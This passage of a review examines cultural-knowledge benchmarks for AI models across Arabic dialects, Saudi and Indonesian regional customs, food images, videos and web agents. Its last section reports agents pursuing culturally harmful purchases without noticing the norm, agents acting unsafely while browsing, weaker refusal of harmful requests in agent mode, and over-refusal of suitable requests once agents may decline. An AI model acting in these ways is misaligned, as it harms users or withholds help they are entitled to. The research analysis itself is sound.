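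Those four countries supply 30% of the dialogues. Without them, GPT-5's score would be about 65%. The team also calculated a more lenient score that accepts any dialect from the right region. GPT-5 got 61% for the Gulf, 65% for the Levant, 73% for the Nile and 93% for North Africa. The average, weighted by the number of dialogues, is about 73%, almost the same as the share of its standard Arabic replies that GlotLID accepted. GlotLID therefore gives little reason to think GPT-5 misses the right region more often than it misses standard Arabic. It can't show whether an Emirati reader would take the reply for Emirati. A useful check would be to run GlotLID on the native speakers' own lines and see how many it rejects.

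The other measure of writing also has problems, because GPT-5 judged its own output along with everyone else's. It rated its own dialect replies 0.956 out of 1 and Gemini's 0.924. For translations into dialect, it gave its own an average of 4.53 out of 5 and the native speakers' 3.86, and it even rated its own as more correct in dialect. The native speakers were told to avoid literal translation, which may have lowered their accuracy scores but doesn't easily explain why their dialect scored lower. People checked the judge's scores for meaning and fluency on samples from four countries, but not its scores for dialect.

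The evidence of a gap is much stronger for Hala-9B. It chose the right reply in dialect 73.3% of the time, but its translations into dialect had a dialect level of only 0.06, meaning they were almost entirely in standard Arabic. Confusion between neighbouring dialects can't explain that. ALLaM-7B showed the opposite pattern. It scored close to chance on multiple choice but was the best of the open models at writing in the target dialect and translating into it. The multiple-choice scores were based on the probabilities each model assigned to the options, which may have understated ALLaM-7B's ability. Either way, these scores would be a poor basis for choosing a small model for a dialect assistant.

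Further training on the dialogues didn't reliably fix the problem. Gemma 2 9B then matched the Moroccan label 56% of the time, up from 18%, but its Egyptian score fell from 68% to 51%. Its overall score rose only from 16.4% to 17.0%. Moroccan has many distinctive words for a model to learn, which may also make the dialect easier for GlotLID to identify.

### Regional customs inside Saudi Arabia

Even a good national test can miss customs that belong to one part of a country. At celebrations in central Saudi Arabia, men in long embroidered coats perform the Ardah, a sword dance with drums and chanted poetry. The coasts have fishing traditions and their own cuisine, and the north is known for its olives. *SaudiCulture* (Ayash, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2025) has 441 questions about the country's west, east, south, north and centre, along with some about customs shared nationwide. One is about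 the traditional clothing of Tehama, an area in the south. Reviewers from each region checked the questions.

The study tested GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Fanar, Jais and AceGPT, which newer models have since overtaken. All five did much worse on specialised or regional questions, particularly those with several correct answers. The highest regional score was GPT-4's 66% in the west, and the lowest was Jais's 16% in the north. Because these scores come from different models, the 50-point gap doesn't show how much harder the north is. The north also has only 54 questions, so 16% is about nine correct answers, and a few more would change the score noticeably.

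A model's average score can hide poor results in the north because few of the benchmark's questions cover that region. If Jais improved from 16% to 66% on the northern questions, its score on all 441 questions would rise by only about six points. Someone comparing national scores could easily overlook a change that mattered a great deal to users in the north.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) conclude from a newer test of Saudi Arabic that models more often distort the level of formality or lose an implied meaning than say something false. They had experts write 31 prompts about idioms, vocabulary, customs and implied meaning, with reference answers and scoring criteria. Four state-of-the-art models averaged between 42.7% and 53.1%. The most common error was ambiguous framing, at 37.3%, while invented facts made up 11.2%.

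These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 94.8% on the dialogues, because the criteria here can subtract marks, whereas a wrong choice among three replies earns zero. Every model scored below zero on at least one prompt. The averages are also imprecise, since there are only 31 prompts. But multiple choice rarely detects this kind of error, because the options already contain the wording.

### Indonesian customs in Javanese and Madurese

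Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and a test in Indonesian, the national language, covers only one of them. Aji and Cohn (2025), in *LoraxBench*, had professional translators put Indonesian test questions into 19 local languages. One of the six tasks has 510 multiple-choice questions about culture. Javanese, Madurese and Sundanese each have separate versions in casual and formal speech. Speakers use the formal style with parents, bosses and some strangers, and the wrong style can sound rude or awkward. Even basic words can differ between the two styles. For example, "me" in Javanese is *aku* in casual speech and *kula* in formal speech.

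All the versions contain the same questions, so their scores can be compared directly. The table shows accuracy for five of the models. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Javanese, casual | Javanese, formal | Madurese, casual | Madurese, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 78.4% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1% | 67.7% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| Sahabat-AI | 72.4% | 70.8% | 51.0% | 49.2% |
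| Gemma 3 12B | 66.5% | 61.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 65.9% | 59.8% | 40.4% | 42.2% |

The number of people who speak a language doesn't determine how well models handle it. Across the benchmark's tasks, models did well in Musi and Banjar, which each have only three or four million speakers. Madurese has about 17 million, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points lower in casual Madurese than in casual Javanese. After correcting for chance, its score falls from 66% in Javanese to 45% in Madurese, and Gemma 3 12B's falls from 50% to 16%. Since the questions are the same in both languages, Gemma 3 12B evidently missed many of them in Madurese because of the language, not because it lacked the knowledge.

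Formal speech is a smaller obstacle. In Aji and Cohn's detailed results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than seven points lower on the cultural questions in formal Javanese than in casual Javanese, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash got about six more questions right in the formal version. Their statement that every model did better in casual Javanese on every task is therefore not quite right. Formal Madurese and Sundanese had no consistent effect.

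Aji and Cohn left questions specific to one province out of LoraxBench so that the remaining questions would still make sense after translation. This makes the comparison between languages fair, but it means the benchmark can't show whether models know the customs of Java or Madura in particular. SaudiCulture was designed to test this kind of regional knowledge.

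## What happens when the cultural cue is in an image or video?

A traveller in China might photograph a plate of food and ask a model which part of the country the dish comes from. The cultural cue is in the photo, and the question itself contains little information about the dish. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, has to identify the food before it can apply any information about regional cooking.

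Unlike a careful translation into dialect, replacing a word with a picture changes how much information the model gets, so it can make a cultural question harder or easier. A close-up of a stew leaves out the name that would have identified the dish, while a wider shot might include a shop sign that reveals the country.

### Film scenes and photographs, 2021 to 2024

*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, an early test with 886 four-option questions about 328 images from Western, East Asian, South Asian and African films and television. One question is why a guest looks so happy, and the model has to infer from the clothes and faces that the scene is a wedding.

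The two models tested, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, had learned the task mostly from Western films. VisualBERT scored 64% on Western scenes and 46% on East Asian ones, and ViLBERT scored 67% and 50%. VisualBERT's regional gap was large on questions about weddings, religion and festivals, but small when the model only had to recognise something like a suit. People living in Britain and the United States scored 91% on a sample of the Western questions and 83% on the East Asian ones, so most of the questions didn't require insider knowledge.

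Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *CVQA*, gathered 10,374 four-option questions about photographs of food, clothing, landmarks and rituals from 30 countries, in local languages and in English. They encouraged contributors to use their own photographs, which models are less likely to have seen in training. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 49.6% and 35.5%. It scored 51.2% on Brazilian questions in Portuguese but only 27.6% on Mongolian questions in Mongolian, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

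CulturalVQA uses open-ended questions. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) asked people from 11 countries to write questions that their compatriots would find easy and outsiders hard. GPT-4o scored 67% and 72% on the two North American countries and between 43% and 56% on the African ones. Awal and colleagues also mention GlobalRG (Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that instead tests how well models retrieve suitable images and locate a named thing within an image.

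A model can sometimes answer a question about an image without seeing it. For example, one CulturalVQA question is which instrument a woman is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee. The answer is a jebena, a kind of coffee pot, and a model could get it from the mention of Ethiopia alone. Awal and colleagues therefore also tested language models on the questions without the images, to see how much the images mattered.

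### Recognising dishes

*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) uses food to test recognising something separately from knowing where it belongs. Its 587 recipes come from MeishiChina, a Chinese website where users post their own. Each recipe has a photograph of the finished dish, photographs of the cooking steps, a list of ingredients and written instructions. There are 200 Chinese dishes and 387 from nine other countries, although the Italian or Thai ones are often Chinese adaptations.

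In the standard four-option questions, a model matches one part of a recipe to another, such as a photograph to a name or a set of cooking steps to a list of ingredients. The leading models got 94% to 97% of these right. They did much worse on yes/no questions, such as whether a photograph shows a given dish. The last two columns give chance-corrected scores.

| Model | Four options | Yes/no | Four options, corrected | Yes/no, corrected |
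|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 78.6% | 95.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 72.5% | 94.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 81.4% | 93.9% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 78.2% | 92.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.4% | 64.4% | 84.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.8% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 38.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction more than doubles the gap, from about 24 points to 50.

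Zeng and colleagues present this as a knowledge-application gap and say that the two formats test the same pairings. But the pairings aren't quite the same, because four of the ten yes/no tasks depend on knowing a dish's cuisine and none of the four-option tasks does. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% when judging whether written instructions matched a photograph, but only 57.8% when judging whether two photographs showed dishes from the same cuisine.

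The yes/no format probably adds some difficulty. GPT-5.1 also scored 58.6% when judging whether cooking photographs matched a list of ingredients, a task that doesn't involve cuisine labels. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 96% on the four-option version of that task. A tendency to answer "no" may be partly responsible, since models and people gave that answer 58% to 65% of the time, although half the correct answers were "yes". Five people averaged 86.9% on a sample of 350 questions, or about 74% after correction, so they found these questions fairly hard too.

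### Placing Chinese dishes by region

In a comparison that kept the number of options the same, Zeng and colleagues showed models 189 Chinese dishes and asked them to choose each dish's regional cuisine from four options. Each dish appeared once as a finished plate and once as a series of cooking steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 did best in the main results, at 56.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 48.9%, down from 96.6% on the standard questions. The article's stated maximum is 56%, but a GPT-5 run with more reasoning in the appendix reached 57.1%.

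Both tests have four options, so a difference in the odds of guessing correctly can't explain this drop of 40 points or more. But the tests also require different knowledge. Someone can recognise lasagne without knowing which part of Italy it comes from, and many Chinese home dishes are less closely tied to one region than lasagne is.

People also found the regional task difficult. Zeng and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to five people, four of them with a background in particular Chinese regional cuisines. The five averaged 61.2%, with scores from 55% to 65%. Taking their majority answer raised the score to 69.0%, which Zeng and colleagues compare with the best models' scores. But five people voting together have an advantage over one model. The best models scored only four or five points below the average person, and a gap that small on 100 questions could be chance.

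Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the harder subject matter. A small trial with 50 dishes from an Italian recipe site also suggests this. GPT-5.1 recognised 96% of the dishes and placed 80% in the right Italian region, a drop of 16 points compared with 48 for the Chinese dishes. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 92% to 56%. If the drop came mainly from a general inability to apply knowledge to pictures, GPT-5.1 should have dropped by similar amounts for the two countries.

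### The same dishes by name

Replacing each photograph with the dish's name is a better way to test whether models fail to use what they know. Zeng and colleagues did this with the same 189 dishes and four options, and edited 20 of the names to remove words that gave away the region. All three models did better with the names than with the photographs.

| Model | From the photograph | From the name | Difference |
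|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% | 11.6 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% | 7.4 points |

In this matched comparison, GPT-5 correctly identified the region of 22 more dishes from their names than from photographs, so for at least 22 dishes it got the region right from the name but not from the picture. As with the norms in CultureForest, getting a fact right in one test didn't guarantee success on a task that depended on it.

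The largest difference may be somewhat inflated. In a second experiment, which used extended reasoning and covered 177 of the dishes, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 58.3% from photographs. That is about 103 correct answers, compared with 97 on all 189 dishes in the first experiment, and the extended reasoning probably explains the improvement. Adding the dish's name to the photograph raised the score by 9.5 points, to 67.8%. GPT-5 gained 10.2 points from this, also reaching 67.8%, so about ten points seems a safer estimate of the difference for both models.

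Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models have the regional knowledge but that seeing a dish doesn't activate it. A simpler possibility is that the models often don't recognise the dish, and the results are consistent with this being the main difficulty. Telling them to identify the dish first and then reason step by step raised their scores by only one or two points, whereas giving them its name helped much more. Once they had the name, they did about as well with the photograph as without it.

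The photograph may also contain too little information for anyone to identify the dish. Two provinces can have braised pork dishes that look alike but use different seasonings, and only the name may tell them apart. To check, researchers could ask models to name each dish without options, then score the regional answers only for dishes named correctly. They could also test people with and without the names. If people also improved by ten points, the photographs would explain the gap better than any weakness in the models.

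### Cooking steps and chilli oil

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models use the sequence of cooking steps or just recognise food from a single picture. For 500 of the standard four-option questions, they kept only the first photograph in each set of steps. Accuracy on the questions with cooking photographs fell by 5.7 points for Claude 4.6, 6.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 11.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus. Accuracy on the other questions, which had no cooking photographs to remove, changed by at most one point.

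The later photographs help, but the models still scored between 85% and 92% with only the first one, so most of these questions don't require following the whole process. The experiment didn't cover the regional task. In the main results for that task, seven of the eight models did better with a picture of the finished dish than with photographs of the cooking.

Regional accuracy, averaged over 11 runs with ten models, was 78% for Sichuan dishes and 19% for Anhui dishes. Sichuan food often has a distinctive red layer of chilli oil, while Anhui specialities such as braised ham with bamboo shoots are harder to distinguish from dishes from neighbouring regions. Zeng and colleagues infer that the models rely on striking visual features.

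Fame could produce a similar pattern. Sichuan cooking is known around the world, so training data probably contains more about it, and models may default to it when the image doesn't settle the answer. This would raise the Sichuan score and could push the score for a less famous cuisine below the 25% expected from guessing, as happened with Anhui. The samples were also small, with only 21 Sichuan dishes and seven Anhui dishes. The 30% average for Shandong, a prestigious cuisine with a plainer appearance, gives the visual explanation some support. Comparing the cuisines using only the dishes' names would be a stronger test, because it would remove visual cues such as chilli oil.

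The pattern of wrong answers is also difficult to interpret. Zeng and colleagues grouped the cuisines into five families and found that between 10% and 22% of each model's wrong answers were cuisines from the same family as the correct one. They calculate that guessing would produce 18% and conclude that the errors look like guesses. But they also say that each question includes at least one wrong option from the correct family, which would put about a third of random errors in that family. By either figure, the models didn't tend to confuse related cuisines. If one third is the right figure, they chose related cuisines less often than they would have by guessing, so guessing doesn't adequately describe their errors either.

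### Everyday facts in words and pictures

CulturalMenuBench suggests that pictures make cultural questions harder, but an earlier comparison found the opposite. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) adapted BLEnD, the everyday-knowledge quiz, to test the same facts in three formats. It kept 313 question templates whose answers could be pictured, covering 16 countries and regions, and used them to make 21,782 four-option questions in each format, all in English.

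One fact is that running is the most popular summer sport in Ethiopia. In the original format, the model chooses Ethiopia's most popular summer sport from volleyball, running, swimming and badminton. In the rephrased format, it chooses which of Spain, Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia has running as its most popular summer sport. The image format keeps the rephrased question but replaces the word "running" with "this sport" and a picture of running.

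Only the last two formats allow a close comparison between words and pictures. The original format requires a different judgment, because it is easier to know that Ethiopians like running than to know that running isn't also the favourite in Spain.

Across 12 models, the average score was 54.0% on the original questions, 52.0% on the rephrased ones and 69.8% on those with pictures. After correcting for chance, the averages are 39%, 36% and 60%. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 69.6%, 63.4% and 92.0%. Only DeepSeek-VL2-small and NVILA-2B, both small models, did worse with pictures than with the rephrased text. All 12 models are from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may score higher in every format.

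Pictures raised the average in every region:

| Region | Original text | Rephrased text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
| United Kingdom | 66.0% | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Mexico | 59.1% | 55.0% | 77.1% |
| Spain | 58.2% | 55.2% | 72.9% |
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| Greece | 54.4% | 48.4% | 74.6% |
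| Iran | 52.1% | 46.3% | 70.3% |
| Azerbaijan | 54.1% | 43.5% | 65.6% |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4% | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| West Java | 44.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Assam | 46.6% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

Reversing the question widened the gap between the best and worst regional averages from 22 points to 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that models fall back on well-known countries when they are unsure of the answer. That would help on American questions and hurt on Algerian ones, which fits the table. With pictures, the gap narrowed to 29 points. Scores rose most for Ethiopia, by 27 points, and least for the United States, by three.

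### Pictures that reveal the country

The most likely reason for the higher scores is that the pictures contain more information than the words they replace. For the main test, Tan and colleagues used an image generator to make all 4,916 pictures, with prompts that named both the answer and the country, such as "photo of running in Ethiopia". The generator could add a landscape, clothing, writing or a flag that points to Ethiopia. A model could then choose the right country without knowing its favourite sport.

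In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to pick the country where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball. It chose North Korea when given the word "chess", but correctly chose Greece when given the picture. A chessboard looks much the same everywhere, so something else in the picture may well have pointed to Greece. Pictures also raised scores by about 26 points on questions about family and education, compared with 17 on questions about food. Many foods look distinctive, but a family outing or a school snack often doesn't unless the background shows the location.

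Tan and colleagues compared their generated images with real photographs that people found on the web for 100 facts. Three models averaged 76.3% on the photographs and 74.7% on the generated images, so the generated images were evidently not much easier. But people looking for the best picture of a custom in a particular country may also choose one that shows which country it is, so both sets could reveal the answer.

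With pictures of the same facts from an older version of the image generator, the three models averaged only 55.0%. They averaged about 53% on the rephrased text questions in the full benchmark, so the older pictures might have given them almost no advantage. Because the result can change by 20 points depending on the image generator, it isn't a reliable measure of how images affect cultural competence in general.

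When models answered the rephrased text version of a question correctly, they usually answered the image version correctly too. On average, they got 52.0% of the text questions right and 42.2% of questions right in both formats. Tan and colleagues see the 42.2% as evidence of a weakness in how models combine words and pictures, but that figure can't be higher than the text score. GPT-4o answered 63.4% of the text questions correctly and 60.8% correctly in both formats, so it got the text version right and the image version wrong on fewer than 3% of all questions. On about 31%, it got only the image version right.

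Low scores on images can also come from trouble with the test format. Tan and colleagues trained four models on rephrased text questions and tested them on image questions from different templates. PaliGemma2-10B's score rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. Its training included no images and none of the tested questions, so it probably learned how to answer this kind of question and could already interpret the images.

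The effect of replacing text with an image depends on what the image adds or removes. Scores fell in the dish experiment, where a photograph replaced a name that identified the dish, but rose in BLEnD-Vis, where the picture replaced a common word such as "running" and probably added clues to the country. BLEnD-Vis therefore doesn't show that images are generally harder than text, or that models understand cultures better when given images.

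In real use, images can come with or without surroundings that hint at the country. A traveller's photograph may include the restaurant and the street outside, which a model can usefully draw on to work out the country, while a cropped picture from a recipe site lacks such clues. Researchers could test the effect of the surroundings by showing each object twice, once against a plain background and once in its usual setting.

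### Festivals, football and long videos

A video can add movement, speech and a sequence of events. *A Culturally-diverse Multilingual Multimodal Video Benchmark & Model* (Shafique, Vayani and colleagues, June 2025) introduces ViMUL-Bench, which has 8,025 questions about 879 videos in 14 languages. Only a third of the questions are about cultural subjects such as festivals, food and local landmarks. The rest come from existing English video tests, which GPT-4o translated and native speakers checked.

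GPT-4o did best overall, with 55.8%. It scored 63.2% in English and 49.6% in Urdu, but the cultural videos differ between most languages, so this gap doesn't come from language alone. Cultural subjects weren't the hardest part of the test. GPT-4o scored 75.1% on festivals and 68.0% on cultural questions about sport, compared with 49.8% on artistic performance, one of the general categories. In a separate comparison, telling it which country a video came from raised its score from 60.8% to 63.3%.

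ViMUL, a model that Shafique and colleagues trained, did better when it was given more of each video. It scored 28.5% with only the questions, 39.0% with one frame from the middle of each video and 49.2% with 32 frames. Most models also did better on multiple choice than on open questions, including ViMUL, which scored 62.8% and 36% respectively.

Some of GPT-4o's errors on cultural videos had little to do with culture. In one Bengali question, it said a goal came from a corner kick, but the video showed a throw-in and a header. In a Sinhala question, it correctly identified a celebration of the Buddha's birth, enlightenment and death, but its answer was ungrammatical. Someone who saw only the scores might attribute both errors to a lack of cultural knowledge.

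*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between models and people. It has 2,400 open-ended questions about 540 videos from 18 combinations of language and country, and the videos average almost 13 minutes. Local experts wrote the questions in their own languages. Each question requires recognising a cultural cue and using at least two other skills, such as counting, listening or putting events in order.

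Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.1% and GPT-5 scored 42.2%. Other people from the same places, who could search the web but not use language models, scored 95.2%. In tests on six of the language-country pairs, Gemini's average rose from 35.9% to 45.9% as its reasoning limit increased from 128 to about 2,000 tokens, and then levelled off. Adding the soundtrack to the pictures improved Gemini's score by 4.3 points on average.

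Gemini did best on the Korean videos (64.3%) and worst on those in Telugu (28.0%) and Tamil (31.6%), two languages of southern India. Singh and colleagues suggest that models have seen less training material from some languages and cultures, but that can't explain the whole pattern. The team counts Russian among the better-resourced languages and Arabic among the less-resourced ones, yet Gemini scored 36.2% on the Russian videos and 47.8% on the Egyptian ones. Each place also has its own videos and questions, and some sets may be harder for models, though people scored above 90% on all of them.

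Singh and colleagues broke the human solutions into steps and checked which ones a model missed. They attribute about 75% of the failures to errors in what they call cultural visual perception, such as looking at the wrong moment or object. For Gemini, they found 37.5 errors per 100 questions in locating things within the picture, but only 5.5 errors of knowledge.

Some of the errors counted as perception may come from a lack of cultural knowledge. A model that doesn't know what a ceremonial garment looks like may pick out the wrong person, and the analysis could count that as an error of perception, so the models may know less about the cultures than the results suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified the errors, including its own. Finding the right moment in a long video is difficult whatever the subject, and Singh and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the errors. Questions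 about the same videos that require no cultural knowledge, such as how many people enter a room, would show how much of the gap remains when culture isn't involved.

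## Do web agents notice when a task breaks a local norm?

A web agent that misses a local cue may buy the wrong gift, not just give a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues tested for this in October 2024 with CASA, a benchmark for agents that shop online or look for advice on a discussion forum. Theirs appears to be the first study to give models the same culturally unsuitable requests both as chatbots and as web agents. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and web agents have become far more capable since then.

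### From a clock to a score

CASA covers 17 countries and has 1,225 requests, all in English. GPT-4o wrote norms, each paired with a request that breaks it. Two language models checked each pair, the team compared the norms with search results, and three native speakers from each country reviewed them. The team dropped any norm that at least two of the three called incorrect. GPT-4o then rewrote the 618 remaining requests to respect the norm, which produced another 607. Some countries have very few requests (France has only two for shopping), so CASA can't support comparisons between all 17 countries.

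In CASA's version of the clock example, the shopper asks for a clock with a loud tick for the friend in China with a new baby. In Chinese, "clock" sounds like "end", and giving one suggests sending someone to their death. In the rewritten request, the shopper asks for a baby blanket or baby clothes instead. In a third version, the shopper mentions only a gift for the friend, and the invented web page provided sells only a few loudly ticking clocks. CASA has 622 invented pages, including forum pages with comments that deny the norm.

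Four measures summarise the responses:

| Measure | Applies to | Share of responses that... |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness coverage rate | Requests that break a norm | mention the broken norm |
| Educational rate | Responses that mentioned the norm | also give correct guidance, such as a better gift |
| Helpfulness rate | Requests that respect the norm | help the user without breaking the norm |
| Violation rate | Invented pages | choose an unsuitable item or rely on a misleading comment |

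When GPT-4o received the clock request as an agent, it decided to type "clock with loud ticking sound" into the shop's search box. The judge, also GPT-4o, gave this 0 for awareness. With a different prompt, the agent explained the belief about clocks, suggested baby clothes, toys or a red packet of money, and stopped. This response earned credit for both awareness and education. Choosing any item on the page of clocks would count as a violation.

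The awareness score depends only on the agent's first response. An agent that searched for clocks and then decided against buying one would still get 0.

The educational rate has a different problem, because every option in the judge's instructions begins with a refusal. None of them fits an agent that warns the shopper and then finds the clock anyway, which might be the best response if the friend collects clocks. The definition of the helpfulness measure mentions the norm, but the instructions for judging helpfulness don't.

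Qiu and colleagues compared the judge with people on ten GPT-4 responses per measure. The correlations were 0.999 for awareness, 0.764 for violations, and 0.509 for both education and helpfulness. With ten yes/no decisions per measure, these values are consistent with no disagreements on awareness, one on violations, and two each on education and helpfulness. Even perfect agreement on ten cases is limited evidence, because a judge that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about one time in ten.

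### The same requests to a chatbot and an agent

As chatbots, the models received the request and a one-line instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. As agents, they received a much longer prompt with rules, a list of possible actions, two worked examples and a text outline of the website's starting page. The table shows how often each model mentioned the broken norm.

| Model | Shopping, chatbot | Shopping, agent | Forum, chatbot | Forum, agent |
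|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 2.5% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 9.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |

In this matched comparison, GPT-4o mentioned the norm as a chatbot but not as an agent on at least 49% of the forum requests, so it had the knowledge and didn't use it. (The percentages fit totals of 354 shopping and 343 forum requests, not the 300 and 318 that the article describes, so the team must have tested a slightly different set.)

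The gap is smaller for shopping, mainly because the chatbots also did badly there. GPT-4o mini even did slightly better as an agent. The chatbots may have done better on forum questions because of how the requests are worded. One forum user who saw a monk with a smartphone in Thailand asks whether it is okay to ask him for a selfie. That prompts the model to consider what is acceptable, whereas the shopper in the clock example only asks for a product.

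The forum results may also understate how well the agents notice norms. If the task is to find out on a forum whether a selfie with a monk is acceptable, searching is a sensible first step, and the results may contain the answer. CASA counts that search as a failure to notice the norm. This objection applies less to the shopping results, since a search for ticking clocks is unlikely to bring up a warning about them.

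In a 2026 review, Bagheri Nezhad cites CASA as evidence that models show weaker cultural awareness in "live browsing settings". But the comparison involves very little browsing. It shows that awareness falls when a model receives an agent's prompt and a starting page, but it doesn't show what happens over a whole shopping session.

### Do agents reduce a request to keywords?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents miss cultural details because they concentrate on extracting keywords for the task. The clock response fits this account, since the agent copied the product description into its search and left out China and the baby.

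The agent may have learned from its prompt to carry out requests without questioning them. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the agent reads the price of a fax machine from a page. In the other, it types "restaurants near CMU" into a search box. Neither example includes a reason to question the request.

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, the team changed them separately and in combination. One change described the agent as having "cultural and social awareness". Another replaced the worked examples with two culturally sensitive ones, in which the agent declines to choose wine for a Muslim friend or a red pen for writing a colleague's name in China. A third explicitly allowed the agent to decline. The original prompt told agents to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, but didn't define "impossible". The third change extended this instruction to inappropriate requests,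 including those that break cultural norms, and told the agent to give its reasons.

| GPT-4's prompt | Shopping | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, original | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Agent, described as culturally aware | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Agent, two sensitive examples | 13.8% | 24.6% |
| Agent, permission to decline | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| Agent, permission and sensitive examples | 32.2% | 53.4% |
| Chatbot, original | 22.0% | 46.9% |
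| Chatbot, described as culturally aware | 47.7% | 68.8% |

GPT-4 could evidently identify many of the norms it had failed to mention. The permission to decline contained no facts about any country, yet it more than doubled the shopping score and quadrupled the forum score. As a chatbot described as culturally aware, GPT-4 mentioned the norm in 47.7% of the shopping requests, nearly nine times as often as it did as an ordinary agent. The sensitive examples are weaker evidence because they contained two cultural facts, and the one about alcohol could have helped with other requests.

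With both changes, the agent did better than the plain chatbot, but it had an advantage because only its prompt mentioned cultural norms. The chatbot described in its prompt as culturally aware still did much better than the agent. This suggests that the agent set-up probably still hurt performance, although the two prompts didn't give equally strong hints.

GPT-4 also responded better to prompting than most of the other models. GPT-3.5 likewise beat its plain chatbot scores on both tasks, with 44.9% on shopping and 60.4% on the forum. But prompting didn't close the gap for every model. GPT-4o scored 25.7% on shopping, above its chatbot score, and 50.9% on the forum, below it. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 9.6% and 27.1%, roughly half its chatbot scores.

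The keyword account explains only part of these results. If agents merely read requests too narrowly, permission to decline shouldn't help much, but it helped GPT-4 about as much as the new examples did. Agents may also notice a problem and carry on because their instructions give them no suitable way to raise it. But the new wording doesn't isolate this cause, because it also suggested that norms matter and asked for reasons, which count toward the awareness score.

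*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested permission to quit separately from guidance on when to quit, though not on cultural tasks. It gave agents 144 simulated tasks with risky gaps in the instructions, such as granting someone access to a home when it isn't clear which person the user means. Telling 12 models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40. GPT-5 scored 1.78 without either instruction, 1.75 with permission alone and 2.11 with the fuller instructions. This suggests that CASA's new wording worked largely because it named broken norms as a reason to stop.

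Another possible explanation is that web pages distract agents. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that agents behaved unsafely in 59% to 75% of tasks that involved browsing, the highest rates for any tool, and partly attributes this to the large amount of page content. In CASA, however, the new prompts raised awareness while the page stayed the same, so page content can't be the whole explanation.

The way a prompt lists an agent's tools can also affect how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time and measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect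 separation. The score was 0.93 for the chatbot prompt and did not change when they added a description of the agent's role. It fell to 0.89 after they added instructions for using tools, and to 0.74 after they added the list of tools. Rewriting that list from computer code into plain text raised the score to 0.89. Making the chatbot prompt as long as the agent prompt had little effect.

CASA's prompt described the possible actions in plain text, so code formatting can't explain its results, although such formatting could affect other agents. The experiment also tested three small open models on harmful requests, and a model may process a taboo differently from a harmful request.

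Pan and colleagues' remedy is to have the model judge a request before it starts acting, with the tools described in plain text. With this check, refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6% on average across four models. A shopping service could check for broken norms in a similar way. Going by the chatbot results above, GPT-4 would have caught just under half of CASA's shopping requests, and only if its instructions mentioned culture. The check would also miss a gift request that becomes a problem only when the agent opens a page full of clocks.

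### What the extra awareness cost

An agent that raises more objections may also raise them when nothing is wrong. With permission to decline and sensitive examples, GPT-4's helpfulness on suitable requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6% on shopping but rose from 73.5% to 78.1% on the forum. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 90.3% to 86.0% on shopping and rose from 86.9% to 88.6% on the forum.

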